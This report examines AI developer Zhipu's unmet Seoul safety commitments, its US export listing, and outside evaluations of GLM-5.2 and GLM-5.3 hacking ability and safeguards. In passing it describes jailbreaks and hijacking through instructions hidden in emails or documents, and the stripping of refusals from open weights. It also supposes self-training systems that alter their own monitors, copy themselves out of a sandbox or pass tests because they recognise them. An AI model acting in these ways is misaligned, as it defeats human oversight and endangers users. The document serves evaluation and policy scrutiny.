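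The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies that it believes support the Chinese military. *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies list* (Stan, 2026) reports that the June 2026 update brought the total to 188. The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China’s military* (2026) identifies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as three of China's "AI champions" on the list. Alibaba and Tencent are investors in Zhipu.

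### Could the listing have stopped Zhipu from publishing a framework?

The Entity List rules control what suppliers send to Zhipu. They don't stop Zhipu from writing and publishing its own safety framework, which wouldn't require an American chip, program or permission. Zhipu could also read the frameworks OpenAI and Anthropic have published, since the export regulations don't cover information that is already public.

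The timing also makes the listing a weak excuse. By 16 January 2025, 240 of the 265 days between the Seoul pledge and the Paris summit had passed, and a company that intended to meet the deadline should have had at least a draft. The listing might explain a delay of a few weeks while managers and lawyers responded, but it can't explain why METR still found no framework in December 2025.

After the listing, Zhipu created an export compliance program covering all eight elements that the Bureau of Industry and Security recommends. The program has a management committee, staff training, internal audits, checks on business partners and a channel for reporting violations. A safety framework requires different expertise, especially for setting risk thresholds, but the program shows that Zhipu could turn a regulator's guidance into written procedures. Zhipu had a stronger incentive to follow export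 law, because breaking it can bring severe penalties, than to keep the Seoul pledge, which has no penalties.

### Could it have discouraged foreign evaluators?

This is more plausible. Suppose an American non-profit wants to know whether a GLM model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. It can download the weights, test the model on its own computers and publish the results without sending Zhipu anything. The US government did much the same when it tested GLM-5.2.

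A closer relationship would be riskier. If the non-profit sent Zhipu its unpublished testing software, or privately explained how to fix the weaknesses it had found, it might be exporting controlled technology to a listed company. Lawyers would have to check each exchange, and a small organization might reasonably decide that this wasn't worth the trouble, even if most exchanges turned out to be legal.

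The listing is therefore most likely to interfere with testing before release, when outsiders need Zhipu's cooperation. Testing an open model is also most useful then, because Zhipu can still change the model in response to the findings and can't recall the weights after release.

But Chinese evaluators could test Zhipu's models without American involvement, and a British institute would have to consider US rules only if it passed on American software or technology. The Seoul text also lets each company decide whether to use outside evaluators. Difficulty finding an American partner might weaken a framework's section on external testing, but Zhipu could still write the rest.

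In October 2026, Beijing proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal would cover models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an API. If it becomes law, Zhipu might find it easier to give foreign evaluators API access than a copy of an unreleased model. API access would still allow many useful tests, but evaluators couldn't study the model's internals or check how easily someone could retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

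### Different questions, connected incentives

One view is that the pledge and the listing are largely unrelated. The Seoul Commitments concern how a company handles severe risks from its own models, whoever might cause or suffer the harm, while the Entity List concerns whether a foreign company threatens American interests. A company could carefully test whether its models help people make biological weapons and also sell planning software to an army. The Seoul text does not forbid military work, so the American accusation could be true even if Zhipu has kept its pledge.

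On this view, Washington was right to ignore the pledge. If signing a voluntary pledge protected companies from export controls, every company at risk of being listed would sign one, and signing would mean even less.

The opposing view is that the listing made cooperation less attractive. MLex expected it to damage business confidence and international cooperation. Zhipu was the first Chinese developer to sign in Seoul and, according to Geopolitechs, the first Chinese large-model company on the Entity List. The US had listed older AI companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek in 2019, over surveillance in Xinjiang. If Zhipu signed partly to gain recognition abroad, the listing took away much of that benefit before the framework was due. Other Chinese companies could conclude that promises to Western governments bring them no benefit.

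American officials described the list as a way to influence behavior. Alan Estevez, the under secretary responsible for it, said the day's changes showed that supporting China's military had consequences and that working with the US brought rewards. His example of a reward was that the same decision removed three Indian nuclear and rare-earth organizations from the list to encourage cooperation on energy. Zhipu had cooperated on AI safety, at least by signing the Seoul pledge, but Estevez was not rewarding that kind of cooperation.

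Both views can be right, since policies with different purposes can affect the same company's incentives. But there is little sign that the listing put Chinese companies off the pledge. MiniMax and 01.AI joined it 22 days after the listing took effect. The other big Chinese developers have stayed out, but they hadn't signed before the listing either. Zhipu never renounced the pledge, and in December 2025 it was still presenting its signature to investors as evidence of its commitment to safety.

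It is also hard to blame the listing for the missing framework when Mistral, which faces no comparable American restrictions, missed the deadline too.

The listing could even have given Zhipu a reason to publish a serious safety framework. A company that Washington has accused of helping the Chinese military needs to reassure foreign customers, and a framework would have been an easy way to start. It probably wouldn't have helped Zhipu get off the list, though. The company plans to base its application for removal on its record of complying with export controls, which is much closer to what the committee cares about.

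## Has Zhipu published the safety framework and risk thresholds it promised?

As of early December 2026, almost 22 months after the deadline it accepted in Seoul, Zhipu does not appear to have published a safety framework or any threshold for severe risk. Its other published safety material describes committees, content filters and forbidden uses, but gives no level of danger at which the company would hold a model back.

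Outside researchers have looked for a framework several times. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) says of Zhipu, "No safety framework publicly found". The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and regularly grades AI companies on safety. METR's researchers came to the same conclusion a month later. The latest check, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and used evidence up to 3 June. It also found that the company "has no published framework". Zhipu has released GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 since then, and no framework seems to have come with any of them.

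### Twelve companies have published one

According to METR, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR listed the other six as having published nothing yet: the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

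A company can publish a framework without keeping the whole pledge. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in only nine of the 12 documents, conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had no capability thresholds, although the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways.

We know about these gaps because the documents are public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the same 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nobody can assess Zhipu this way without a public framework.

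A first framework doesn't have to be very good, because the company can revise it. METR's *Published company policies*, a newer index, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from the first in September 2023 to the current version 3.4. Zhipu could have published a short and partly wrong document in February 2025 and corrected it since.

### What Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies about the status of the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Zhipu chose "Published & Implementation in progress" over "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". OpenAI and xAI gave the same answer, but unlike Zhipu, both are on METR's list.

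Zhipu may have been thinking of a different document. *AutoGLM*, an entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, lists two statements from Zhipu's developer platform under safety frameworks, one on self-discipline and one on content safety. Zhipu had also signed the Chinese industry pledge a few months earlier. It may also have circulated a framework internally and counted that as publishing. None of these would satisfy the Seoul text, which calls for a public document focused on severe risks.

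Some of the company's other answers were better than those of its American competitors. Zhipu said it had a written policy that requires it to tell a regulator, though not the public, when a model exceeds the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold. OpenAI and xAI said they had no such policy. Zhipu's answer also implies that it has set such a threshold, since the policy would otherwise never apply, but it has not published one.

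Zhipu also said it had done task-specific fine-tuning, a demanding test of a model's dangerous abilities. Testers train a copy of the model to be as good as possible at something dangerous, such as planning a chemical attack, and then measure how good it becomes. This is the right test for a company that publishes weights, because anyone who downloads a model can train it the same way. Zhipu said it had covered biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion and politics before releasing its flagship model at the time. OpenAI and xAI had done no such testing, and OpenAI said it did not need to for models whose weights it keeps private.

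This is the most reassuring answer Zhipu gave, but the company doesn't seem to have published the results. It also didn't say what it would have done if the retrained model had been good at planning chemical attacks.

Zhipu said that in an emergency it could restore an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours and quickly restrict what a model can do, and that it had tested both within the past year. It had a written emergency plan, a named incident commander and a 24-hour line to government agencies, but did not claim to have held a full live drill. These measures cover only the models on Zhipu's own servers.

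The institute also asked whether companies had a plan for keeping AGI controllable. Zhipu said it had an internal plan but preferred not to release it because its models had not yet reached AGI. Publishing the plan before then would be more useful, because outsiders could find mistakes before anyone has to rely on it.

### The 2026 answers

Zhipu answered the institute's survey again in 2026, the only Chinese company to do so. In its answers, published with the July index, Zhipu said it had not commissioned any independent organization to test its most capable public model for dangerous abilities before release. The other four companies that responded (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all done so.

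Zhipu's policy was still to notify no authority other than a regulator. It disclosed more about its safety staff, information it had called confidential the year before. Its Safety Center, with at least ten technical employees, works on "immediate product safety", such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Ten people would be about 1% of Zhipu's permanent staff. The company listed no team for longer-term research, such as how to control a model more capable than the people supervising it.

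Zhipu reported no changes on whistleblowing since the previous year and skipped the detailed questions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was the only assessed company that had published its full whistleblowing policy at the time. In 2026, the institute recommended that Zhipu establish a policy and publicize it.

Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) describes an email address where Zhipu staff can report corruption anonymously. The company offers protection against retaliation, and cash rewards for people who give their names and supply key evidence. An engineer who thought a model was too dangerous to release could presumably write to the same address, but Zhipu doesn't mention that use. The committee responsible for the channel consists of senior managers, who may be the people pressing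 for the release.

### What Zhipu has published instead

The same April 2026 report contains Zhipu's fullest public account of how it governs its models. An ethics committee reviews each model before development and again before launch. An internal team attacks the models to look for weaknesses, and the company has a three-tier plan for security incidents. Zhipu is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems.

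These measures are real governance, but most of them concern what a chatbot says. Zhipu filters output with a database of over 500,000 sensitive terms, gives more weight to mainstream media in its training data, and aligns its labeling rules with "core socialist values". A model could meet all of these requirements and still be very good at breaking into a power company's network.

In the report, Zhipu also uses the phrase "red lines" for its bans on using its technology for lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance that infringes on citizens' privacy and other unethical purposes. These rules restrict customers' conduct rather than addressing a model's capabilities, as a Seoul threshold does.

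The ethics committee could in principle reject a dangerous model, but Zhipu hasn't published the committee's criteria or said whether the committee has ever rejected anything. The report doesn't mention the Seoul pledge, even though Zhipu had told investors a few months earlier that it had signed it.

Zhipu has published even less safety information on AutoGLM, which acts directly on people's phones and computers. The AI Agent Index researchers found no outside testing, no program for reporting security flaws, and no mention of risk evaluation in three technical papers on the system. They did find that users can stop the agent at any time and that it asks for their input before steps such as logging in or paying.

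Chinese law may partly substitute for a framework. Zhipu has registered its algorithms and chatbot with the authorities, as the index entry notes, and regulators could presumably stop a launch. But the Future of Life Institute index reports its reviewers' view that relying entirely on government guidance is "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. If regulators have given Zhipu a limit on, say, help with biological weapons, neither they nor Zhipu have published it.

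### The eight commitments one by one

When Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, a researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (ChinaTechNews, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Zhipu had released the model "without meaningful safeguards".

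Zhipu has also worked with more than ten security teams, including ones from Tsinghua and Tencent. Yicai reported that they had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects and had begun reporting them to China's national databases. This work is useful, but the teams were testing other people's software, while Commitment VIII is about the role of outsiders in assessing the risks of Zhipu's own models.

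The verdicts below are judgments, and some of the "partly met" ones are generous.

| Commitment | Verdict | Public evidence | Where the public record is silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I. Assess risks | Partly met | Zhipu describes reviews before launch and told the Future of Life Institute that it had tested five areas of misuse. It published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 | Most test results, and whether every release gets the same tests |
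| II. Set thresholds | Not met | No published threshold and no example of an intolerable risk | Whether private thresholds exist |
| III. Explain how to stay below them | Not met | Zhipu lists protections such as screening risky requests, but no threshold for them to meet. Fasano and colleagues judged them inadequate | How much protection Zhipu thinks is enough |
| IV. Set out what happens at a threshold | Not met | Zhipu delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 but published no rule for delaying or stopping | Whether any test result would have stopped either release |
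| V. Keep investing | Partly met | A safety team of at least ten, and a plan to spend heavily on interpretability | Actual spending on safety |
| VI. Assign responsibility | Partly met | Ethics and security committees, described in the *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* | Who can stop a release because of a severe risk |
| VII. Inform the public | Partly met | Survey answers and some governance details, but no framework | What Zhipu has told the Chinese government |
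| VIII. Explain outsiders' role | Partly met | Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release | Whether outsiders have reviewed its risk procedures |

Based on public evidence, Zhipu has not fully met any of the eight Seoul commitments, and it has not even partly met the three that depend on risk thresholds. If Zhipu has set thresholds privately, its record is better than it appears, but it still has not kept its pledge to publish them.

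Commitment VIII of the Seoul text lets a company decide whether outsiders take part at all, so Zhipu partly met it by admitting that it had commissioned no outside testing.

### How other developers limit automated AI research

The missing thresholds matter most for AI that improves AI, because building it is one of Zhipu's main goals. If a model could do the work of AI researchers, its developer might produce a new generation of models in weeks, and abilities such as hacking could improve faster than anyone could test them.

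Six of the 12 published frameworks treat automated AI research as a separate risk, according to METR. The six are from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

OpenAI's framework, which has a category for AI self-improvement, uses two levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI promises not to deploy it until protections have reduced the risk enough. If a model under development reaches "Critical", the company must also have protections in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The second rule is especially important for self-improvement, because a system that is rewriting its successor could cause problems inside the laboratory even if it is never released.

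Anthropic's May 2025 policy was more concrete. One of its thresholds was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. If a model reached that threshold, Anthropic would have to protect the weights better against theft and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed models in seven areas, including uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It used "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk, and was based on a general framework the laboratory had written with Concordia AI. Zhipu therefore also had a Chinese example to follow by July 2025, five months after its deadline.

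Published thresholds can still be weak. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. A skeptic could reasonably conclude that Zhipu has only skipped a promise that other companies made and then weakened.

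Still, when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, anyone could compare the two and object. If Zhipu has private thresholds, it could raise them without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Does reaching a step oblige Zhipu to do anything?

Zhipu hasn't attached a safety obligation to any of its stages toward AGI. Self-learning was the fourth stage in 2024 and the third in 2025, and the company didn't say either time that reaching it would require extra tests, stronger security or a delay.

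The thresholds in the 2026 ladder mark when a model is good enough to sell as the next kind of product, not when it is dangerous enough to need more protection. The same ability can bring a model to both points. For example, a model that judges its own work correctly has reached the last step of the ladder, where it needs no supervision. Under a good safety framework, this would be a reason to check the model more carefully, because people would be about to stop supervising it.

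The Touch High plan makes it more important to know whether Zhipu has published its safety framework and risk thresholds, because the plan aims for full self-training, which would let systems rewrite their own code in a sandbox. If such a system writes code that deletes files or tries to copy itself elsewhere, the sandbox should contain the damage.

A sandbox works only while the system stays in it. Zhipu wants to use what the system produces, so an improved model will eventually have to come out, and the company may then publish its weights. Suppose a system rewrites its training code 300 times in a week and the final model scores 10% higher on programming tests. Someone has to decide whether a person reads all 300 changes, whether the new model goes through every safety test again, and whether the system may alter the software that monitors it. A safety framework is meant to answer such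 questions, but Tang didn't address them in his letter.

Zhipu could write a simple rule without waiting for better science. The yellow line might be a system that does half the engineering work on a new GLM version by itself. From then on, a person would have to approve each change to the training code. The red line might be a system that trains a better successor with no human help. The company would then stop until outside testers had examined both models. These thresholds are debatable, but Zhipu would know what to do when it reached them.

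### The safety goal in the Touch High plan

Tang made what he called "ultimate safety governance" the plan's fourth research goal and wrote that it was the one he most wanted to stress. In his view, safety constraints have to become stronger as capabilities grow, and safety is a precondition for being allowed to use a technology this powerful.

Tang rejected safety measures that developers add afterwards, and said Zhipu would write human ethics, social norms and national law into the model's values as basic axioms. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a model has learned such values and will keep them, though this approach sounds more robust than a filter. With open weights, someone could also train those values away. Ethics and national law can conflict, and Tang didn't say which should take precedence.

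His most specific promise was to invest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its decisions. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and its developers can see all of them without knowing what they do. Researchers look for patterns of activity that represent something meaningful, such as a programming error or an intention to deceive. They then strengthen or suppress the pattern and check whether the model's behavior changes as expected.

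If this worked reliably, it could be very useful for self-training. A developer could check whether a model behaved well in tests because it had good aims or because it had recognized the test. It doesn't work reliably yet. Some reviewers for the Future of Life Institute index also noted that "detection is not prevention", meaning that even a perfect method would only reveal a problem, and someone would still have to fix it.

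Tang used the phrase *bai yi ji*, "on the order of ten billion", to describe "resources", which could include computing power as well as cash. He named no currency, but yuan is the natural reading in a letter to Chinese staff. Ten billion yuan is about US$1.5 billion. He gave no separate period for the sum, but the plan as a whole runs for two years.

That would be over three times what Zhipu spent on all research and development in 2025, and about two-thirds of what the company set aside for research and development from its July share sale. It would be almost impossible to spend that much on people, because even at a generous three million yuan per researcher per year, it would pay for over 1,600 interpretability researchers for two years, more than Zhipu's permanent staff at the end of 2025.

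So either most of the money would have to go to computing power, or Tang had a longer period in mind, or the figure was more of an ambition than a budget. Counting computing power generously could make a large difference, since some of the chips used to train a model could also count toward studying it. Zhipu hasn't published a breakdown that would settle this. But even a tenth of the sum would fund a serious research program, which would be a big change for a company whose safety team had described its work a few months earlier as immediate product safety.

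### Tang's warnings about self-improvement

By November 2026 Tang was speaking more directly about the danger of recursive self-improvement, which he had promoted in July. According to Li, he thought systems able to improve their own development could transform research and create new risks for human oversight.

Oversight would suffer. The engineers Tang wants AI to outpace are also the people most likely to notice problems, partly because they work slowly enough to read the code. If a system produces a new version of itself every day and a proper safety evaluation takes two weeks, the evaluators will always be studying an outdated version. Zhipu could use AI to evaluate AI, but a flaw that one version passes on to the next might also affect the evaluator.

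Tang deserves credit for saying this about his own company's strategy, because leaders who are raising money for a technology don't always draw attention to how people might lose control of it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) had already noted that leaders at Zhipu, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were speaking more explicitly about existential risks, but that this had not yet led to quantitative safety plans.

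Neither a warning nor a research goal commits Zhipu to anything. If the company spends ten billion yuan on interpretability and learns very little, it can continue self-training as before without breaking a promise. A limit would have to make self-training depend on progress in interpretability. For example, Zhipu could promise not to let a system rewrite its own training code until researchers can reliably detect whether it is hiding something from them.

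Tang came close to this in July, when he wrote that work on superintelligence must advance together with work on superalignment, which means keeping such an AI acting as people intend. He didn't say what Zhipu would do if superalignment fell behind.

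## How has Zhipu handled the risks of the models it released?

Zhipu was more careful with the second of its two big releases of mid-2026. It published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, as soon as it released the model, without any results on how well the model refused dangerous requests. In August it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because the model had become so good at hacking. But Zhipu fixed the length of this delay at the start and named no test result that would have extended it.

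### Safety in the technical reports

Zhipu's technical reports used to include a safety section. *ChatGLM* (2024), which covers GLM-4 and came out the month after the Seoul summit, has one called "Safety and Risks", and *GLM-4.5* (2025) also has one. Both sections rely on SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories, including ethics, mental health, privacy and illegal activities. GLM-4.5 scored 89.87, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (89.71) and slightly below the Chinese model Kimi K2 (90.48).

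SafetyBench measures whether a model can pick the safe answer from a list. *ChatGLM* describes the benchmark's illegal activities category as a test of basic legal knowledge. GLM-4.5 scored 91% in that category, but a model could score 100% and still help someone break into a network. None of the seven categories specifically covers cyberattacks or biological weapons, the kind of severe risk that the Seoul pledge concerns.

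The February 2026 report on GLM-5 omits even this. It describes the model's training in great detail and gives about 20 benchmark results, but no safety test results. In the general stage of reinforcement learning, Zhipu rewarded the model for correct answers, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks. The report doesn't discuss harmful requests.

The GLM-5 report does include the hacking test CyberGym, but lists it among the coding benchmarks. GLM-5 scored 43.2%, up from 23.5% for GLM-4.7 less than two months earlier. The report presents this as a significant improvement and doesn't mention misuse. If Zhipu had set a risk threshold for hacking, a score that nearly doubled in two months would have been a good reason to check how close the model was to that threshold.

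Zhipu may have done safety work that it didn't report. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests when American officials tested it, so Zhipu had presumably trained it to refuse them. But outsiders had to learn about these refusals from their own tests. There may be no report newer than the one on GLM-5, since the GLM-5.3 model page still lists that report as the one to cite.

*GLM-5* also reports that Zhipu first released the model anonymously, as "Pony Alpha", on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Zhipu wanted opinions that didn't depend on its name, and a quarter of the users it counted guessed that the model came from Anthropic. In August it also released GLM-5.3-Flash anonymously, as "Ox Alpha". This is a fair way to get honest feedback, but a user who found something dangerous in either model wouldn't have known which company to tell.

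### How the US government tested GLM-5.2

The most detailed outside assessment of GLM-5.2 comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, which also runs the Entity List. CAISI finished its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published a summary on 17 July (CAISI, 2026).

The testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own cloud servers, so they didn't need Zhipu's help. They used Zhipu's recommended settings and first reproduced two of its published benchmark scores to check that they were running the model properly.

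To compare overall ability, CAISI combined results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models using item response theory, a method developed for scoring exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The testers estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then plotted ability on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of completing a task, a model 400 points above it has a 91% chance.

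On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On a separate scale for hacking, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, both overall and in hacking, but that it lagged behind the best American models.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
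| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix problems in real software | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

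CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't have trained on its questions. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on public science questions but did much worse on PortBench. The public leaderboards in June probably made the model look closer to its American competitors than it was, at least in programming.

### Mixed results on safeguards

CAISI tested two kinds of protection. The first was whether GLM-5.2 refuses to help people do harm. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that had a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

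But GLM-5.2 never refused in ten longer tasks in which it worked as an agent to develop attacks on software. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though fewer than the other Chinese models tested.

The second kind of protection was against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document that an agent will read. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open models, but not for as long as the American closed models.

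CAISI deliberately compared the models' safeguards under different conditions. It tested the American models with all the protections that ordinary customers face, including separate programs that screen requests in some areas. It tested GLM-5.2 with only the safeguards built into the model, because a person running a downloaded copy would face no others. Zhipu's own service might therefore block more than these results suggest. Someone with the weights could also remove the refusals, so CAISI treats its figures as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

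According to CAISI, Zhipu had not published any results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, safeguards or hijacking. That was less than it disclosed for GLM-5 in February, when it published a CyberGym score.

The department that made the assessment has blacklisted Zhipu, so it may be biased. But the assessment includes several results favorable to Zhipu, and British testers reached the same conclusion about the model's hacking ability.

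### SaferAI's criticism

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, was harsher. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology capabilities. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks (those that could help either medicine or weapons). Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking benchmark on it.

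Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A slightly weaker model that always helps can be more dangerous than a stronger one that usually refuses.

Different tasks probably explain why SaferAI's result seems to contradict the American finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests. CAISI also counted no refusals when it had the model do the technical work behind an attack. Both sets of results fit a model that refuses openly criminal requests and little else.

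Refusing more requests can also hinder people who defend networks, because they need help with many of the same tasks as attackers. A company that runs its own service can try to tell the two groups apart by checking who its customers are. The developer of a downloaded model can't check who is using it, so it has to choose one level of caution for everyone, and users can then remove that caution.

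### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best recent open models perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure of four months comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. Some suit a data analyst who knows little about security, while others would normally require an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty.

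The figure of seven months comes from simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One imitates a company with about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. The simulated networks also have no defenders.

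The gap gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model can suddenly find a new class of software flaw, companies with access to it have a few months to fix their systems before anyone can download a model with the same skill. Safeguards added little to that time, since AISI found that they mostly didn't hinder its tests. A full attempt at the simulated company attack was also cheaper with GLM-5.2, at about $46 compared with $85 for either Claude model.

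The estimate doesn't show whether open models can keep up with a sudden jump. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made one of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 was well behind both.

That August, Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Zhipu and CAISI didn't run the benchmark in exactly the same way, but they got similar scores for GLM-5.2 (24.4% and 21.4%), so a rough comparison is reasonable. On this one benchmark, an open model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview about four months after the April jump.

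### Why Zhipu held back GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August with a warning about the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls. Subscribers to Zhipu's coding service could already use the model. Zhipu also set up a tiered program for selected security partners, who worked with the model in controlled environments, presumably with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers.

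The reason for the delay is clear from Zhipu's own results, which it published on the model page.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best American model listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% (Fable 5) |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% (Fable 5) |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 of 869 tasks | 293 of 869 tasks (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks. In each, the model gets a real program with a known vulnerability and has to produce an input that triggers it, usually crashing the program. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2, so it solved about 110 more tasks and failed about a third fewer. It also beat every American model listed, but only by about ten tasks in a single run, which could easily be luck.

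The other two benchmarks are more worrying because they test whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, which is harder than triggering a crash and much more useful to a criminal. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on one and more than tripled it on the other, though it remained far behind the best American models on both.

Zhipu describes this as an "emergent" capability that developed faster than it expected, which is only partly right. Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Zhipu wanted the model to get better at finding flaws but didn't intend it to get so much better at exploiting them. The two skills overlap a lot, so a company that trains one should expect some improvement in the other. Zhipu could have tested for exploitation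 throughout training and decided in advance what score would be too high.

### Who tested the model, and what did Zhipu publish?

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the two weeks as a safety evaluation with "vetted security partners". The partners may include security teams that had used GLM models to look for flaws in other people's software.

Outside testers are a good idea because they have less reason than Zhipu to want a quick release, and security specialists know more about real attacks than most model developers do. But Zhipu chose the testers and made the final decision itself. Without the testers' findings, the public can't tell whether they approved of the release, asked for changes that Zhipu made, or raised objections that it overruled.

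The model page contains the three hacking scores and a careful account of how Zhipu obtained them, including the steps it took to prevent cheating. It doesn't cover how often GLM-5.3 refuses harmful requests, how it handles sensitive biology or how well it resists hijacking. The American testers had found mixed results for GLM-5.2 in these areas a month earlier, so a comparison of the two models would have been useful.

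### The 2,436 vulnerabilities

Zhipu also launched a website on 14 August to disclose the 2,436 software flaws its models had found in 269 projects. Axios reported that Zhipu rated over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and that some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers.

The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the flaws have been confirmed, because automated searches produce many false alarms and duplicates. The Italian technology site noze pointed to the original CyberGym paper, in which 759 crashes yielded only nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws. If Zhipu's 2,436 flaws were all unchecked crashes, the same ratio would leave about 29. That estimate is probably much too low, because Zhipu has graded the flaws by severity and must have examined them to some extent. A better measure of the program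 would be the number of flaws that the affected projects have accepted and fixed.

The security teams' reports to China's national vulnerability databases are a normal part of security work and help organizations find out which of their programs need updating. But users are safe only once a program's maintainers release a fix and the users install it. Until then, any government that knows about the flaw could use it for spying, which is a good reason to tell the maintainers before the databases, or at least at the same time. Many of Linux's maintainers and users are outside China.

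Zhipu has also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, which avoids much of this problem if the results go straight to the people who can fix the code.

### What could two weeks have changed?

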